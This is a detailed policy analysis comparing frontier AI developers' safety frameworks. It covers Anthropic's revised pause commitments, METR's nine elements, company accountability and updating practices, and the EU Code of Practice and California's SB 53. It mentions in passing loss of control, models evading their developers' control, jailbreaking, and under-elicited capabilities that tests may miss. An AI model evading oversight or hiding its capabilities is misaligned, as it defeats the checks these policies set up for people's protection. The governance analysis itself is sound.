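Anthropic's policy contained all four parts of a halt clause: a trigger, a scope, a condition for restarting, and room for discretion. Missing safeguards would trigger a halt to both deployment and training, and Anthropic could restart once it met the ASL-3 standard. Its main discretion was over interim measures, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

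#### The current clause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, replaced the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate with commitments that depend on what Anthropic's competitors are doing. These commitments remain in version 3.4, effective from 8 July, the newest version in METR's *Published company policies*.

The table applies version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to four possible situations. Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model in the first situation and already has one in the other three.

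| Situation | Does Anthropic commit to a delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for their safety | Yes, until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
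| A competitor has such a model but can't make a strong argument for its safety | No |
| The evidence about competitors is unclear | No firm commitment; Anthropic will use its best judgement |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it doesn't promise to delay anything while it catches up.

Anthropic's obligation to wait can end if a rival's progress erases its lead. This is an unusual condition for restarting, because the rival's progress doesn't make Anthropic's model any safer.

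The commitments to delay also start at a very high level of capability. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI is automating AI research. A model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon might be far below this level. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause or withdraw such a model if it lacked the ASL-3 safeguards or an equally good substitute. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least that strong, but doesn't specify what it will stop doing if they prove inadequate.

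In April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in other cases. It described the changes in that update as mostly clarifications. The added sentence makes a voluntary pause more plausible, but it obliges the company only to consider one.

#### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In the policy itself, Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what every developer does, so a pause by one may achieve little. If careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet,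 but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This is a serious argument, and METR accepted a version of it in 2023, allowing for continued scaling if rivals posed an unacceptable risk. But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose two companies with equally capable models both adopt Anthropic's new clause, and neither can show that its model is safe. Neither has a lead or a safe competitor to match, so neither has to stop. The clause can help careful companies keep to a high standard once they have all reached it, but it can't make any of them pause first.

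Anthropic argues that companies can't solve the problem alone, and that the best solution is for outside bodies to judge the safety of all relevant developers, preferably under similar rules in different countries. In the meantime, if Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an external body that oversees the company's mission) must explicitly approve the Risk Report behind the decision. This makes it harder to use competition as an excuse, although both bodies could still approve.

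#### The critics' response

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, predicts that some people will be upset about the move away from hard commitments. It argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have understood the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

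A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* rejected this defence, arguing that if the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. The commenter had understood the policy as unconditional and called the change to a conditional one "massive". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also summarises the first policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't implement adequate mitigations in time.

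Version 2.2 partly supports both sides. In a footnote, Anthropic disclosed an exception to its promise. It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Critics are right that the rewrite made a major change. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause unless it could point to a dangerous rival, while version 3.4 requires a delay only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are safe. The difference matters most when nobody knows much about other companies' models, which Anthropic expects to be the case often. The old policy required a pause in that situation, and the new one leaves the decision to Anthropic.

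METR has published no marks for version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic would probably keep its marks for halting deployment and halting development. Anthropic still promises to delay both in some circumstances, which is more than Google DeepMind promises in the passage for which METR gave it the same two marks.

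## Accountability and procedures for updating the policy

The last two common elements cover who makes the judgements that a safety policy leaves to the company, who checks those judgements, and how the company can change the policy.

METR defines the two elements as follows:

- **Accountability:** "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms" that encourage a company to carry out its policy properly.
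- **Updating:** "intentions to update the policy periodically, with protocols detailing how this will be done".

Both definitions require only intentions, and all twelve companies had both marks in December 2025, so neither mark distinguishes strong policies from weak ones.

### The four parts of accountability

METR's accountability element combines a named decision-maker, internal checks, outside review and public reporting. The table shows what the five companies offered in the policies METR marked in December. It draws on the passages METR quotes and, for xAI and Nvidia, other parts of their policies.

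| Company | Decision-maker | Internal checks | Outside review | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit, board oversight, protected reporting by employees | None that METR quotes | Evaluations and risk rating |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Reports to senior executives when a model crosses a threshold | None that METR quotes | Information about evaluations, at launch |
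| xAI | Not stated; "risk owners" handle mitigation | Anonymous reporting by employees | Optional | Optional |
| Nvidia | A committee, for the riskiest models | Separate risk-management teams | None that METR quotes | Model cards |
| Cohere | Chief Scientist | None that METR quotes | Customers may run their own tests | Model documentation and evaluation results |

#### Who decides

Microsoft's executives receive the results of tests before and after mitigation, along with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation must include arguments that the model's risk is low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The executives must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's ultimate capabilities.

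Amazon's testing team must report any model that crosses a critical threshold to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the mitigations and review the safeguard tests before deciding whether to launch. The head of model development has an interest in launching the model. The Chief Security Officer and legal counsel may balance that, but Amazon doesn't explain what happens if they disagree with the head of model development or each other.

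Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the Chief Scientist. This makes it clear who is responsible, but METR quotes nothing about anyone reviewing the decision.

For Nvidia, METR quotes only general statements, such as that the company's governance structures "clearly define roles and responsibilities". Simkin and colleagues are more specific in a part of the policy that METR doesn't quote. Nvidia scores each model from 1 to 5 on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and the highest of the three scores determines who has to approve it:

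- **Level 5:** an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, approves a detailed risk assessment.
- **Level 4:** the leader of the business unit gives approval, also after a detailed assessment.
- **Level 3:** engineers document their mitigations and test results, with periodic reviews.
- **Levels 1 and 2:** engineers document their test results.

Under Nvidia's policy, frontier models start at level 5. Nvidia can lower a model to level 4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and technically restricting it to those conditions. The restriction can reduce the risk, but the lower level also moves the decision from a committee to a business leader, who may have a commercial interest in the release. The committee is also part of Nvidia, so at most it is independent of the product team.

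#### Internal checks

Microsoft has the strongest internal checks of the five. Its auditors and board can examine how the executives apply the framework, and employees can report concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. These totals don't show how often a review stopped a release.

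xAI's August 2025 policy also let employees report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation. In its December 2025 version, xAI added periodic audits by its risk owners, the people responsible for reducing particular risks. This is a weak check because the risk owners would be auditing their own work.

xAI removed those audits in June 2026 and now relies on legal and compliance reviews, which could be more independent. But it also removed the promise to protect employees who report breaches. The current text mentions only "employee escalation" as one way of discovering incidents.

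#### Outside review

METR explains that outside scrutiny lets qualified experts validate a company's safety claims. None of the five companies commits to outside scrutiny in the accountability passages METR quotes. Microsoft's "independent internal audit" does not qualify because it is internal. Cohere's customers can test a model before building a product on it, but they are more likely to look for problems in their own product than for severe risks to the public.

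In its August 2025 policy, xAI said it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its safety publications. Its February draft had made a firmer commitment to testing, saying that internal and external teams would try to break Grok's safeguards. xAI had removed that commitment by the December 2025 version.

Some of the other seven companies promise more. G42 commits to an annual external review of its framework, and Anthropic's version 2.2 included a third-party check of its compliance about once a year. OpenAI had the accountability mark in both March and December, although it weakened its promise between the two. In the passage METR quoted in March, OpenAI said independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In the December passage, OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when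 available and feasible".

#### Public reporting

Microsoft's promise to publish a model's risk classification is useful because outsiders can compare the rating with the published test results. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, but the passage METR quotes doesn't specify how much.

Cohere publishes evaluation results and model limitations, but it has no capability thresholds to compare the results against. Nvidia records relevant data from its risk evaluations in its model cards.

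xAI's 2025 policies listed four things that it "may publish": reviews of whether it had followed its framework, benchmark results, measures of how much of its code its models write, and surveys of employees' expectations about AI. The code measure could have given outsiders an early sign that AI was automating xAI's research. xAI dropped the whole list in June 2026. It now promises to document the results of its risk assessments, but not to publish them.

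### Why xAI and Nvidia gained the accountability mark

xAI and Nvidia were the only companies without the accountability mark in March 2025. By December xAI had revised its policy, but Nvidia probably had not.

#### xAI

xAI's draft already had most of what later earned the mark. xAI (2025) intended to appoint risk owners, for example one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also promised anonymous reporting and described what it would do if it learned of an imminent threat.

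By August, xAI described appointing risk owners as its current approach, but it no longer gave the example of assigning one to each area. It had also weakened its emergency steps. The table shows these steps in three versions of the policy.

| Step | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the authorities | Would immediately notify law enforcement | May notify law enforcement, if it decides this is warranted | Will send incident reports when the law requires it |
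| Cut off users involved in the event | Would take steps to do so | May take steps to do so | May take steps to do so |
| Shut down a system that makes catastrophe more likely | Would do so temporarily | May do so temporarily | May do so temporarily, with "catastrophic event" changed to "risk" |
| Review the event afterwards | Would do so | May do so | May do so |

The draft wasn't a firm commitment either, because it listed steps xAI would "potentially" take. But the August wording gave the company more discretion at every step, and METR quoted it as evidence for the new mark.

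METR credited xAI's draft with weight security because xAI intended to implement it, so the draft's restriction to future models probably doesn't explain why METR withheld the accountability mark. The definition of accountability also requires only intentions, so xAI should have had that mark in March. The new mark therefore shows little improvement in xAI's oversight.

#### Nvidia

The label "Applicable from August 2025" on Nvidia's policy probably refers to a start date that Nvidia set in advance, not to a revision made after the March edition. A copy of the document stored on 12 March 2025 already has that label.

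If so, the governance passage that METR quoted in December was probably already there in March. METR may have overlooked it then, or assumed that Nvidia covered governance in a separate policy.

The quoted passage describes Nvidia's internal teams, training and communication with employees, but no external oversight, so it supports only half of the definition. The mark is easier to defend if METR also counts the approval levels and model cards described elsewhere in the policy, though external oversight would still depend on Nvidia reporting on itself.

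### How often companies promise to update their policies

METR's updating mark covers very different promises. Microsoft and Amazon set an interval, while xAI, Nvidia and Cohere state only that they will update their policies or intend to. Those three don't meet METR's definition that requires protocols, but METR seems to have used the looser definition in its chapter on updating, which doesn't require them.

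Even Microsoft and Amazon promise only to review their frameworks regularly, not to revise them each time, although Amazon will also update its framework as needed after significant technological developments.

The table compares each promise with what the company has done since.

| Company | Promise | Revisions | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements every six months | One, in February 2026 | Unclear; the discussions are internal |
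| Amazon | Revisit the framework at least once a year | None listed by December 2025 | Unclear; the first review was due in February 2026 |
| xAI, February 2025 | Release an updated version within three months | August 2025 | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Publish updates, with no date | December 2025 and June 2026 | Yes |
| Nvidia | Review and update "regularly" | None recorded by December 2025 | No deadline to check |
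| Cohere | Update as it develops new best practices | None by March 2026 | No deadline to check |

Microsoft revised its framework a year after publishing it, which fits a six-monthly schedule if the August 2025 discussion led to no changes, but outsiders can't tell whether that discussion took place. Amazon could also have kept its promise without revising its policy.

xAI broke the only promise with a deadline that outsiders could check. xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February, so the update was due on 10 May. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported four days after the deadline that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the delay. xAI published the finished policy on 20 August, 102 days late. Counting from the second draft, which repeated the promise on 20 February, it was still three months late.

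xAI then dropped the deadline but revised its policy twice in the next ten months, more often than any of the other four. In December 2025 it promised to update the policy before launching major new capabilities and in response to incidents. The June 2026 version took effect about a week before the company released Grok 4.5, which fits that promise, although the timing may be a coincidence. That version now promises only to review the policy "periodically".

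A company can revise its policy often without promising a fixed interval. The passage on updates that METR quotes from Anthropic sets no interval, yet METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A fixed interval is still useful because outsiders can notice when a company misses it, as The Midas Project did with xAI, whereas Nvidia's "regularly" gives them no deadline to check.

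### Who approves changes, and whether the public can follow them

Updates can weaken a policy. Microsoft acknowledges that scientific advances may "remove the need for existing requirements". METR's evidence of updating for Magic includes the company's statement that it may raise its threshold over time, which would let more capable models avoid extra scrutiny. Because METR's mark is the same whether a change strengthens or weakens a policy, the approval process and the public record matter more than how often a company makes changes.

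#### Approval

Among the five companies, only Microsoft names someone, its Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews policy changes before they take effect. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a stronger check because the board doesn't run the company day to day. Magic also requires board approval to change its threshold, with input from outside security and safety advisers.

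#### Publication

Microsoft promises to publish updates when it adopts them, but only "where appropriate". In its August 2025 policy, xAI said it intended to publish updates. In its earlier draft, it had promised to publish material changes to its benchmarks or thresholds "within a reasonable period". In the passages METR quotes on updating, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere don't say whether they will publish changes.

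Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a clearer rule, requiring the company to publish a new version before the changes took effect and record the differences in a change log. Employees and outsiders could therefore object before the new rules applied, although Anthropic didn't promise a minimum notice period.

#### Reasons

In the passages METR quotes, none of the five companies promises to explain changes to its policy. Microsoft included a change log in the first version of its policy and kept one in the 2026 revision. A change log helps readers find what is different, but it can list a change without explaining it.

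xAI has no change log in its June 2026 policy. When it removed its limits on answering restricted questions and on lying, it neither mentioned the removal nor gave a reason in the new text. A reader has to compare the two versions to discover that the limits are gone, and still can't tell whether xAI found a better test, considered the limits too strict or had a model that failed them.

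## What EU and California rules require of the same elements

In the December edition, METR places extracts from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models and California's SB 53 beside the companies' own wording. METR warns that a company whose policy lacks an element found in these rules is not necessarily out of compliance. The rule may not cover the company or may not be in force yet, or the company may keep separate compliance documents.

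### The Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary, but companies can sign and follow it to show that they meet their obligations under a binding law, the EU's AI Act. The Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and further ones on providers of the most advanced models, which it classes as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, following the Code takes less administrative work and gives more legal certainty than showing compliance in other ways. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

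Of the Code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security deals with METR's elements, and it matters only to providers of models with systemic risk. Four risks always count as systemic: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk that a signatory identifies, it must:

1. define measurable risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached;
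2. describe the safeguards that each tier would call for, and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far;
3. assess the risk fully before putting the model on the market;
4. proceed with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable.

The first rule is close to METR's definition of a capability threshold. Under the Code, measures of behaviour can only supplement measures of capability, so xAI's old limits on answering restricted questions and on lying could not have served as tiers on their own. Microsoft's qualitative grades might qualify, since a tier has to be measurable but doesn't have to be numerical.

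The fourth rule is a halt condition that is broader than most companies' own. It covers development as well as release, and applies as soon as a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will become unacceptable. Its weakness is that each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The signatory must justify those criteria, however, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it.

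### SB 53

SB 53 is an ordinary law, which companies within its scope have to follow whether or not they sign anything. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers". A company is one if it meets two tests:

- It has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
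- Its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

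SB 53's definition is narrower than some company thresholds. For cyberattacks, it covers only a model that acts largely on its own, while Amazon's threshold covers a model that helps a moderately skilled person find and exploit vulnerabilities. But the law is stricter than Microsoft's policy on public information. It excludes information that people can already get elsewhere in a similar form, but only if the source isn't another foundation model. Its baseline therefore doesn't rise as public models improve, unlike Microsoft's.

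A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. It must review the framework yearly and publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification for each.

For most topics, SB 53 requires a description but doesn't set a standard, so a company could describe a very high threshold or a very loose one. But it must follow its own framework and can face a civil penalty if it doesn't. Amazon's promise not to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, for example, would become enforceable if it appeared in a framework under the law. A company that made no such promise couldn't be penalized for breaking it, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

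### The nine elements in both texts

The table combines METR's extracts with the full text of SB 53 and the Code's rules on frameworks.

| Element | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds |
| Weight security | Adequate cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights |
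| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and malicious fine-tuning | Describe how the company applies safeguards in response to its assessments |
| Halting deployment | Release the model only if its risks are acceptable | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy |
| Halting development | Continue development only if the risks are acceptable | Nothing |
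| Elicitation | State-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating the model | Nothing |
| Evaluation frequency | Lighter tests at set trigger points, and a full assessment before release | Publish summaries of risk assessments by the time of each release; report on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Accountability | Assign responsibility at every level, with external assurance "as appropriate" | Describe internal governance and the use of third parties; give employees an anonymous reporting channel |
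| Updating | Assess the framework at least every 12 months; record how and why it changed | Review the framework yearly; publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |

METR quotes SB 53 under seven of the nine elements, leaving out halting development and elicitation. The law never requires a developer to stop training a model. It uses the word "elicit" only in its definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes deceptive behaviour that a test was designed to bring out.

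METR reads SB 53 generously on halting deployment. It quotes the requirement that developers describe how they review their safeguards before deploying a model. A developer could do that review, find its safeguards inadequate and still release the model without breaking this rule, unless its own framework forbade the release. SB 53 therefore contains neither of METR's two halt conditions.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the US think tank CSIS, the bill's "kill switch" would have required the complete shutdown of models that exceeded certain risk thresholds. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement.

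The lack of a rule on elicitation weakens the duties on thresholds and reporting. A developer could set a sensible threshold, test its model with little effort and truthfully publish a low result. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

The law is also weak on outside review. According to CSIS, lawmakers amended the bill in July 2025 to require developers to hire a third-party evaluator, then removed the requirement. Developers now only have to disclose how far they involved one. Illinois has since approved a bill, SB 315, that requires third-party evaluation.

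### Which rules apply to the five companies

Amazon and Microsoft were among the first 26 signatories of the Code, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list of 9 September 2026 also includes Cohere, but not Nvidia. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach".

It is harder to establish which companies count as large frontier developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily pass the revenue test, but whether they qualify also depends on how much computing power they used to train their own models. Hosting or selling another company's model doesn't count, because the duties fall on whoever trained it.

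| Company | Code of Practice | Large frontier developer under SB 53? | Framework published since the rules appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed in full | Passes the revenue test; training compute unconfirmed | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Signed in full | Passes the revenue test; training compute unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter | Presents its framework as complying with the law | December 2025 and June 2026 |
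| Nvidia | Not signed | Passes the revenue test; training compute unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| Cohere | Signed in full | Probably not, as a much smaller company | None by March 2026 |

#### Microsoft

Microsoft's policy was already marked for all nine elements, so neither text adds one that it lacked. Its 2026 framework still shows the influence of the new rules. It covers models that fall under frontier AI laws, and it adds two capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation, that are on the Code's list of systemic risks.

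#### Amazon

The element missing from Amazon's policy was a condition for halting development. If Amazon provides a model with systemic risk, the Code now bars the company from continuing to develop a model whose risks are unacceptable, including one kept for internal AI research.

SB 53 covers internal use, though it doesn't fill this gap. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and has separate rules for models a company uses itself. If Amazon is a large frontier developer, it must describe how it manages the risks of internal use and send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. The passages METR quotes from Amazon's February 2025 policy mention neither internal use nor third-party assessment, so that policy alone would probably not satisfy SB 53.

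#### xAI

xAI lacked marks for halting development, elicitation and evaluation frequency. As a signatory of the safety chapter, it has now accepted all three for any model with systemic risk. SB 53 covers only the last of them, and only in part, since it requires an assessment by the time of release but no tests during training.

In June 2026, xAI dropped the two numerical limits from its policy without explanation. These were its only measured conditions for release, so removing them looks like a material modification. If SB 53 applies to xAI, the company had 30 days to publish a justification, which it could have done in a separate document. The Code requires a change log describing how and why the framework has changed, and the published June text has none.

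This doesn't prove that xAI broke either rule. Under the Code, signatories give their framework to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. xAI could have given the AI Office a framework with a change log and defined risk tiers that outsiders can't read.

xAI also removed its promise to protect employees who report breaches, but SB 53 may limit the effect of that change. The law prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents when those employees report serious dangers or violations. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

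#### Nvidia

Nvidia's policy lacked capability thresholds, a condition for halting deployment, and provisions on elicitation and on how often to evaluate models. The Code doesn't require Nvidia to add these, but the AI Act still applies to any general-purpose model it provides in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. They can do so without adopting the Code's tiers or its rule on halting.

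If Nvidia is a large frontier developer, SB 53 requires it to describe its thresholds and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases frontier models. Nvidia says it isn't developing frontier models, but the law may still apply because it defines them by the number of computing operations used in training, not by comparison with rival models. Nvidia could therefore train a model that the law covers but its own policy doesn't.

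#### Cohere

Cohere's policy lacked five elements: capability thresholds, both halt conditions, elicitation and evaluation frequency. Cohere signed the Code, which contains all five, but the safety chapter creates these duties only for models with systemic risk. The Commission lets companies sign that chapter even if they neither have nor plan such a model, so Cohere's signature doesn't show that it has one or that these duties apply to it.

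If Cohere does provide such a model, its launch standard of no significant regressions from earlier models would not be enough. Cohere would need tiers based on what the model can do, and it could not release a model with unacceptable risks just because the previous one was equally risky.

### When authorities can enforce the rules

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission's powers include requesting information, demanding access to a model and ordering its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

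SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just passes the revenue test. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more to Microsoft or Amazon than the penalty.

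It is unclear whether either authority has acted against any of the five companies. Much of the early supervision will not be public. In California, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowing are due from 1 January 2027.

SB 53 could be weakened before California has enforced it much. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and CSIS describes a White House campaign for a light-touch national law that would override state AI rules. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such rules in court.

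## What a mark for presence leaves out, compared with graded assessments

METR is one of several groups that have compared frontier safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum published a list of the policies' components in November 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute followed with a paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson on emerging practices. Like METR, it illustrates each practice with quotes from the policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that all three describe practices without scoring them. Such descriptions help a company decide what to put in a policy, but they don't show whose policy is stronger.

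Stelling and colleagues do score the policies, and so does the Future of Life Institute in its Summer 2026 index. The table compares their methods with METR's.

| | METR | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published policies | Published policies | Policies, model cards, research, benchmark results and a company survey |
| Criteria | 9 elements | 65 criteria | 37 indicators, 4 of them on safety frameworks |
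| Result | Present or absent | 0 to 100 per cent | Letter grades |
| Judges | Not described | Four researchers | Panel of seven experts |
| Which of the five companies | All | All | Only xAI |

Stelling and colleagues assessed the policies available in October 2025, which appear to be the versions METR marked that December, so any differences between their results and METR's come from the method rather than the policy text.

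### The study with 65 criteria

The study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Its criteria are adapted from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds risks, including unfamiliar ones, and works out how they could lead to harm.
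- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would warn that a model exceeds it.
- **Risk treatment:** security, safeguards and continued monitoring.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who checks the decisions and what the company publishes.

Each criterion has a checklist. For elicitation, the checklist covers whether the company justifies its claim that testers try as hard as a real attacker would, and whether it gives details such as the computing power used for fine-tuning. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. A policy that barely mentions a subject gets 10, one with a structured approach but important gaps gets 50, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

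One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained, so the published figures don't show how much two people working alone would have differed.

The table lists each company's scores beside its number of METR marks. The median is the middle score, and the last row combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

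| Company | METR's marks | Overall score | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| **Microsoft** | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
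| **Amazon** | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| **xAI** | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| **Nvidia** | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| **Cohere** | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practices combined | | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

These figures come from a version revised in 2026. An earlier version gave Anthropic 35 per cent and the combined best practices 52 per cent. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, which came third.

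The scores are low partly because the criteria are, as Stelling and colleagues put it, aspirational. No company scores above 50 per cent in any dimension. A more achievable target is 54 per cent, the score a company would get by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion. That is three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow board committees, risk officers and auditors from older industries. It is narrowest in risk analysis, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods for AI.

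Some of those best practices come from the five companies, despite their low total scores. Amazon has the highest score for security measures, Microsoft for making named executives responsible for risks, and Nvidia for its emergency procedures. Cohere has the highest score for explaining which risks it prioritizes, because it rates the likelihood and severity of each harm.

But the 54 per cent figure is for a hypothetical policy that nobody has written. Stelling and colleagues observe that companies outside the leading group may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which would make ambitious promises easier to publish. A practice that suits one company may also not work at another.

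### How the order of the five companies compares

The five companies rank in the same order on both measures, except that Microsoft ties with Amazon and xAI ties with Nvidia in the study. The gaps between companies are very different, however. Microsoft has nine marks and Nvidia has five, but Microsoft scores only two points more. Cohere has one mark fewer than Nvidia but scores half as much.

The match between marks and scores also weakens when all twelve companies are compared. The six companies with every mark score from 18 to 34 per cent. Magic has seven marks but scores below xAI and Nvidia, which have six and five.

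Microsoft's low score is partly due to risk identification, which METR's elements don't cover. It gets 7 per cent in this category, the joint lowest score, because its 2025 policy doesn't justify its choice of risks or show how they could lead to harm. METR lists the threat models in each policy, but gives no mark for how the company chose them.

xAI has the opposite profile. It scores above the median for risk identification because it published the steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Its 5 per cent for risk treatment is the lowest of the twelve, even though it has METR's marks for both weight security and deployment mitigations.

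### Where marks and scores agree

Several of the study's criteria closely resemble METR's elements. The table pairs each element with its nearest counterpart. A tick or dash is METR's mark, and the percentage is the study's score.

| METR's element | Nearest criterion or dimension | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Nvidia | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Risk thresholds described in words | ✓ 25% | ✓ 25% | ✓ 25% | – 10% | – 10% |
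| Weight security | Security measures | ✓ 49% | ✓ 74% | ✓ 0% | ✓ 30% | ✓ 19% |
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards against misuse | ✓ 25% | ✓ 25% | ✓ 19% | ✓ 19% | ✓ 15% |
| Halting deployment and development | Policy on pausing | Both, 25% | Deployment only, 25% | Deployment only, 50% | Development only, 25% | Neither, 0% |
| Elicitation | Testing as hard as an attacker would | ✓ 75% | ✓ 25% | – 0% | – 0% | – 0% |
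| Evaluation frequency | Evaluation frequency | ✓ 75% | ✓ 0% | – 0% | – 0% | – 0% |
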